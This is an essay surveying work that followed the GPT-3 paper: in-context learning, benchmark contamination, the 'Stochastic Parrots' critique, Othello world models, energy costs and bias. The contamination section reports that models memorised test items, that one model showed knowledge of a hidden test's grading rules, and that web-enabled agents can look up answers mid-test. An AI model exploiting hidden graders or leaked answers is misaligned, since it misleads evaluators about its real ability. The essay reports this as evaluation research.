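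Random labels contain no rule to learn, so in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels instead. They labeled every positive review in the prompt as negative and every negative review as positive. A model that follows these examples should get nearly every answer wrong by the original labels. GPT-3's accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing, so the examples disrupted its usual answers without getting it to adopt the reversed rule. The accuracy of a later OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly did adopt the reversed rule.

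OpenAI had not published that model's size, but Google's PaLM models, which differ only in size, showed a similar trend. This supports the GPT-3 paper's claim that larger models make better use of examples, but GPT-3 itself was not large enough on these tasks. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes much the same failure in small models. With reversed labels, about half of their answers on film reviews matched the examples, no better than chance.

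The word "few" is also a problem. Brown and colleagues tried different wordings and numbers of examples on practice questions with known answers, and used whatever worked best. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected that this uses many more labelled examples than the prompt contains. They used only five examples to choose prompts for GPT-3 and eight other models on a test of factual knowledge. Accuracy was 5 to 7 points below what the best prompts achieved, and for GPT-3 one standard selection method found the best prompt only 21% of the time. Someone with only a few examples should therefore expect lower scores than the paper reports. The comparison between large and small models is less affected, because Brown and colleagues chose prompts this way for all of them.

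More recent work has mostly moved away from a yes-or-no answer. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2024), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, replied to Min and colleagues that models do learn how inputs relate to labels, but not the way an ordinary learning algorithm would. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that adding examples to a prompt is mathematically equivalent to removing them and making a small, temporary change to some of the model's parameters. So GPT-3 could be learning from a prompt even though its stored parameters stay fixed. But an unhelpful prompt can also be equivalent to such a change, so the mathematics alone doesn't show that a model has learned the task.

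de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argued that the process meets the mathematical definition of learning, but found in a large set of experiments that it generalises poorly to unfamiliar tasks. "Learners" in the GPT-3 paper's title is therefore defensible, especially for the artificial puzzles. On many of the ordinary benchmarks, the examples probably did more to show GPT-3 what sort of answer to give than to teach it how to find one.

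### Contamination in current benchmarks

Brown and colleagues could search their own training data, but outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, so they look for signs of memorisation in its output. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave four publicly available models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep generating text after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to generate the test's next questions, in order and with the correct answers, although none of them was in the prompt.

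ERNIE reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, together with the official solutions. It kept the typo "examble" in one problem. It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz of which Brown and colleagues had flagged only 6% of the questions in 2020. A DeepSeek model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. None of the four models wrote out a complete PIQA question, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that PIQA questions were absent from their training data.

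When Qin and colleagues marked every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell by only 1.5 points. This scoring is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised.

Such reversals may be unusual. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) points out that if every model has memorised a benchmark about equally, all the scores rise and the ranking stays the same. This supports GPT-3's central result, which compares eight models trained on text from the same sources, more than it supports the claims of beating other teams' systems. But larger models can memorise more, which could exaggerate the benefits of scale.

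The leading commercial models show signs of contamination too. One test is to hide a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model for its exact wording, which is hard to guess. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all supplied the wording much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU's law questions fell by 19.8 points when the questions referred to things indirectly. Some of that drop may be because indirect questions are harder.

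Writing new questions helps but no longer fully solves the problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, warns that a model with web access can look up the answers during the test, even if none of them was in its training data.

Keeping the marking rules secret doesn't always work either. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model tested on long practical tasks, to list its instructions for harmonising a tune in the style of Bach, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, which the instructions don't mention. During ordinary attempts, an automated judge found apparent references to hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for the previous Kimi model.

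## The "Stochastic Parrots" paper on meaning and the costs of scale

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell asked whether language models can be too big. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Gebru and Mitchell led Google's team on the ethics of AI, and Mitchell signed the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The paper surveys the risks of large language models in general. GPT-3 is one of twelve models in its table, which also includes Google's Switch-C, with about nine times as many parameters.

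In late 2020 Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper from the conference or take its employees' names off it. She refused to do either without further discussion and wrote that she would plan to leave if Google did not agree to this. On 2 December, days before the GPT-3 paper won its award, Google told her it was accepting her resignation, but Gebru said the company had fired her.

### The octopus and the parrot

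Bender's argument starts from the training data, whereas Marcus and Davis argued from GPT-3's mistakes. She had set it out in July 2020 in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), written with the computational linguist Alexander Koller. Bender and Koller (2020) call the observable side of language "form", such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, and write it as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is what a speaker intends to convey with it. Understanding means getting from *e* to *i*. A language model's training data contain only the *e*'s, so Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of text can teach a model the pairing.

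They illustrate this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. The octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. Small talk goes well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that to similar messages, and A may well be satisfied. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks, and she asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything.

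Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 the bear question, and one of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also asked it five times to complete "Three plus five equals". It failed every time, and they argued that the sum was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. That claim was already wrong when their paper came out, because GPT-3 is such a model and could add two-digit numbers. Bender and Koller had underestimated how much a model can learn from form, but this doesn't refute their argument about meaning, since a child can learn to add symbols without knowing that they stand for quantities.

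They did allow that photographs paired with text could supply some meaning, as could computer code that comes with tests of what a program should output. The GPT-3 paper comes close to their view when it lists the model's lack of contact with the physical world among its limitations.

"Stochastic Parrots" adopts this argument and also explains why people are fooled. Readers look for an intention behind any sentence in a language they speak and find one even where there is none, so coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". Bender and colleagues describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, "without any reference to meaning". The word "stochastic" in the title means governed by chance. As an example of the damage misplaced trust can do, they cite a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation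 software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew.

Calling a language model a stochastic parrot implies that its output recombines text from its training data, that it has no model of the world, and that its words don't refer to anything. Later evidence affects these claims very differently.

### A board, a rhyme and a proof

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a network can form a model of the world from sequences alone. The researchers trained a small network of the same general type as GPT-3 on 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and turn over the ones they trap. Each game was only a list of the squares played, with no mention of a board, two colours or any rules. The trained network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the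 time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening squares and trained another copy without the games that began there. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then examined the network with probes, small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from its internal activity. The probes classified each square as empty, black or white. At the best layer they got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. So Li and colleagues altered the internal activity until the probe classified a single disc as the opposite colour, and the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later found that seven language models, including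 GPT-2 and Llama 2, also learned the layout of the board.

This is strong evidence that training on sequences can produce an internal model of whatever generated them. It also weakens another of Bender and Koller's examples, in which a model is trained on all the Java programs on GitHub but never sees one run. They thought the text of the programs held no information about how to run them. An Othello transcript doesn't show the board either, but each move limits the ones that can follow, so a model can infer the board from the moves. A model can presumably infer facts about the world from ordinary writing in a similar way, though far less completely.

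Before the Othello experiment, Bender and Koller had said that internal representations don't count as meaning, because nothing connects them to things outside the model. The experiment can't settle that point, because the network has never had any contact with a real board, even though its internal board matches one.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) have since traced the internal mechanisms of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one case, Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Anthropic had guessed that it would write the second line word by word without much forethought. But according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, Claude was already considering words that rhyme with "grab it" at the line break, and it composed the line to end in "rabbit". "Haphazardly" is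 therefore the wrong word for how Claude wrote the line, but rhyme is a matter of form, and planning one is not evidence that "rabbit" refers to rabbits.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude is a much better test of novelty, because there was no earlier proof to copy. It also answers the point about readers supplying the coherence, because Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors. Alpöge guided the work, but recombining existing sentences would not have produced this result.

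It is less useful as evidence about reference. A computer can check a Lean proof by its form alone, but someone who knew what the symbols stood for had to check that the formal statement expressed the Riemann hypothesis, and human experts had done that.

Bender and Koller's argument covers systems trained on form alone. It may still be right about GPT-3, but most systems people use today have had other kinds of training too. Calling them "stochastic parrots" misleadingly suggests that they can't produce anything new and have no internal models. Whether their words refer to anything is still arguable.

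Bender still holds this position. In *The AI Con*, a 2025 book written with the sociologist Alex Hanna, she calls such systems "synthetic text extruding machines". If meaning requires a speaker who intends something, better answers alone can't show that a model means what it writes. Bender and Koller had already applied this reasoning to translation, writing that if a model trained only on text ever translated accurately, it might mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This reasoning is consistent, but it makes the argument of little use for predicting what the next model will be able to do.

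### Energy and emissions

The GPT-3 paper has a short section on energy. It gives the amount of computation used for training, but not the electricity consumed or the resulting emissions. For using the trained model, it gives a figure of about 0.4 kilowatt-hours to generate 100 pages.

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, estimated the rest, using measurements from OpenAI:

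10,000 chips × 330 watts × 14.8 days × 24 hours × 1.10 ≈ 1,290 megawatt-hours

The factor of 1.10 covers cooling and other overheads. Patterson and colleagues' own figure, from less rounded inputs, is 1,287 megawatt-hours. At the average emissions rate for American electricity, this produces the equivalent of 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as three round trips by a passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. The electricity figure is fairly solid, but the emissions figure is less certain because they didn't know the actual power supply of the Microsoft data centre, and they found that location can change emissions five- to tenfold.

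"Stochastic Parrots" gives no energy figure for GPT-3. It cites an earlier estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for a translation model designed by an automated search, and compares this with 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, used the records of Google's actual search and calculated 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. Strubell's team had assumed that the search used full-size tasks, but it had used small trial ones. Bender and colleagues had therefore picked a bad example, but they did not exaggerate what a large model could emit, since training GPT-3 emitted nearly twice as much as the mistaken estimate.

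The number of parameters is a poor guide to energy use. Google's Switch Transformer had 1.5 trillion parameters but needed only about a seventh as much electricity to train as GPT-3, because it used a tiny fraction of them for each word.

Brown and colleagues answered worries about the energy used in training by spreading it over everything the model does afterwards. Patterson and colleagues added that a model that learns from a prompt doesn't need retraining for every new task. This is a good reply for training. By the GPT-3 paper's own figure, the model would have to write about 320 million pages to use as much electricity as its training did. But a popular model can pass that point, and then most of the energy goes into running it. Patterson and colleagues cite an estimate by the chipmaker Nvidia that running models already made up 80 to 90% of the machine-learning workload, and "Stochastic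 Parrots" also warned that use might outweigh training.

More recent official figures mostly cover the energy used to run models. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, the electricity used to train GPT-3 would be enough for about 5.4 billion prompts. Google's figure excludes training, and a median for short text prompts doesn't help much in estimating the energy use of long tasks. The International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that all data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for only part of that.

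Bender and colleagues also asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, to suffer environmental harm from English language models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. Training GPT-3 emitted about as much greenhouse gas as 110 average people do in a year, which is too little to noticeably affect sea levels. The objection is more persuasive when applied to the whole industry, where its strength depends on how quickly use grows and how clean the electricity is.

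### Whose language the model learned

Collecting more of the web doesn't necessarily make a corpus more representative, because the same groups may write most of the added text. Bender and colleagues pointed out that young people and people in rich countries are more likely to be online. Harassment also drives some groups off the large sites, and a web crawler is less likely to find the smaller sites where they gather, because few other pages link to them.

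Filtering narrows the selection again. OpenAI trained a classifier to find the pages in Common Crawl that most resembled Wikipedia, books and the pages used to train GPT-2. Users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to those GPT-2 pages. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Reddit users hadn't written most of the pages, but their choice of links helped to define what counted as good writing. The filter also let some other pages through at random. By the formula in the GPT-3 paper's appendix, a page with the lowest possible score had about a 1 in 500 chance of being kept.

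OpenAI checked that the filter improved the model's predictions on a range of other texts, but Bender and colleagues pointed out that nobody had measured what else it removed. They gave a clearer example from the training data for Switch-C, which excluded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them to do with sex. This removes pornography, but also pages where gay and transgender people write about themselves.

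There is good evidence that the selection of training data was skewed. Bender and colleagues went further and wrote that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the training data than in the population. They inferred this from who writes online and how sites moderate them, without counting such views in the data or the population, so their claim is plausible but unproven.

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 for bias in their own paper. They gave it prompts such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations, and 83% of the occupations were more likely to be followed by a male word than a female one. Adding "competent" before the occupation strengthened this bias towards men, while adding "incompetent" left it about the same. When GPT-3 and smaller versions of it generated text about race, the words associated with "Black" had the lowest sentiment score in five of seven models.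 The researchers warned that this method also picks up discussions of subjects such as slavery. The differences between racial groups narrowed slightly in the larger models, so these results don't suggest that size made this bias worse.

Brown and colleagues also found that GPT-3 used "violent" and "terrorism" more often with Islam than with other religions. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) had GPT-3 continue the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the continuations contained violent language. For Christians the figure was about 15%. When they asked GPT-3 to complete an analogy, it matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time. Putting a favourable sentence such as "Muslims are hard-working" before the prompt reduced the violent share, which fell to 20% with the six most effective adjectives.

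Abid and colleagues counted violence by searching for keywords, including parts of words. Their list contains "shot", so a story about two men ordering shots of vodka would count as violent. But they used the same list for every religion, and such false positives are unlikely to explain a gap of about 50 percentage points.

OpenAI's later training reduced GPT-3's association of Muslims with violence but did not remove it. In *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023) repeated the test on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human ratings. They checked the keyword matches by hand and found few violent continuations and only a weak bias. But when they replaced the word "Muslims" with common Muslim names, the rate of violent continuations rose several-fold. The extra training seems to have reduced the bias mainly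 for the explicit label. When the prompt named the religion, the later ChatGPT showed a much stronger bias than InstructGPT, though a weaker one than Abid and colleagues had found in GPT-3.

### The recommendations

Bender and colleagues recommended that researchers consider a project's environmental impact and financial cost before starting it, and collect no more data than they can document. They also suggested "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. They advised researchers to consult the people a system might harm and to put more effort into methods that don't depend on ever larger models.

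In "Stochastic Parrots", Bender and colleagues told researchers to weigh risks against benefits but hardly examined the benefits themselves. They acknowledged that large models had improved scores on many tasks. The only application they discussed at any length was speech recognition, which can provide captions for deaf people, and they said larger models might not be the only way to improve it. That is too little to decide whether any particular model is too big. In their defence, they were writing about risks they thought the field had neglected. The GPT-3 paper's discussion of broader impact, which the award committee praised, also concentrates on harms. Brown and colleagues explained that they did this to encourage research on the harms, not because they thought the harms were greater than the benefits.

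Companies built larger models anyway, and the benefits now include help with mathematical research. The paper's advice about documentation has held up better than its doubts about scale, because public records of training data would have helped to settle the disputes over contamination.
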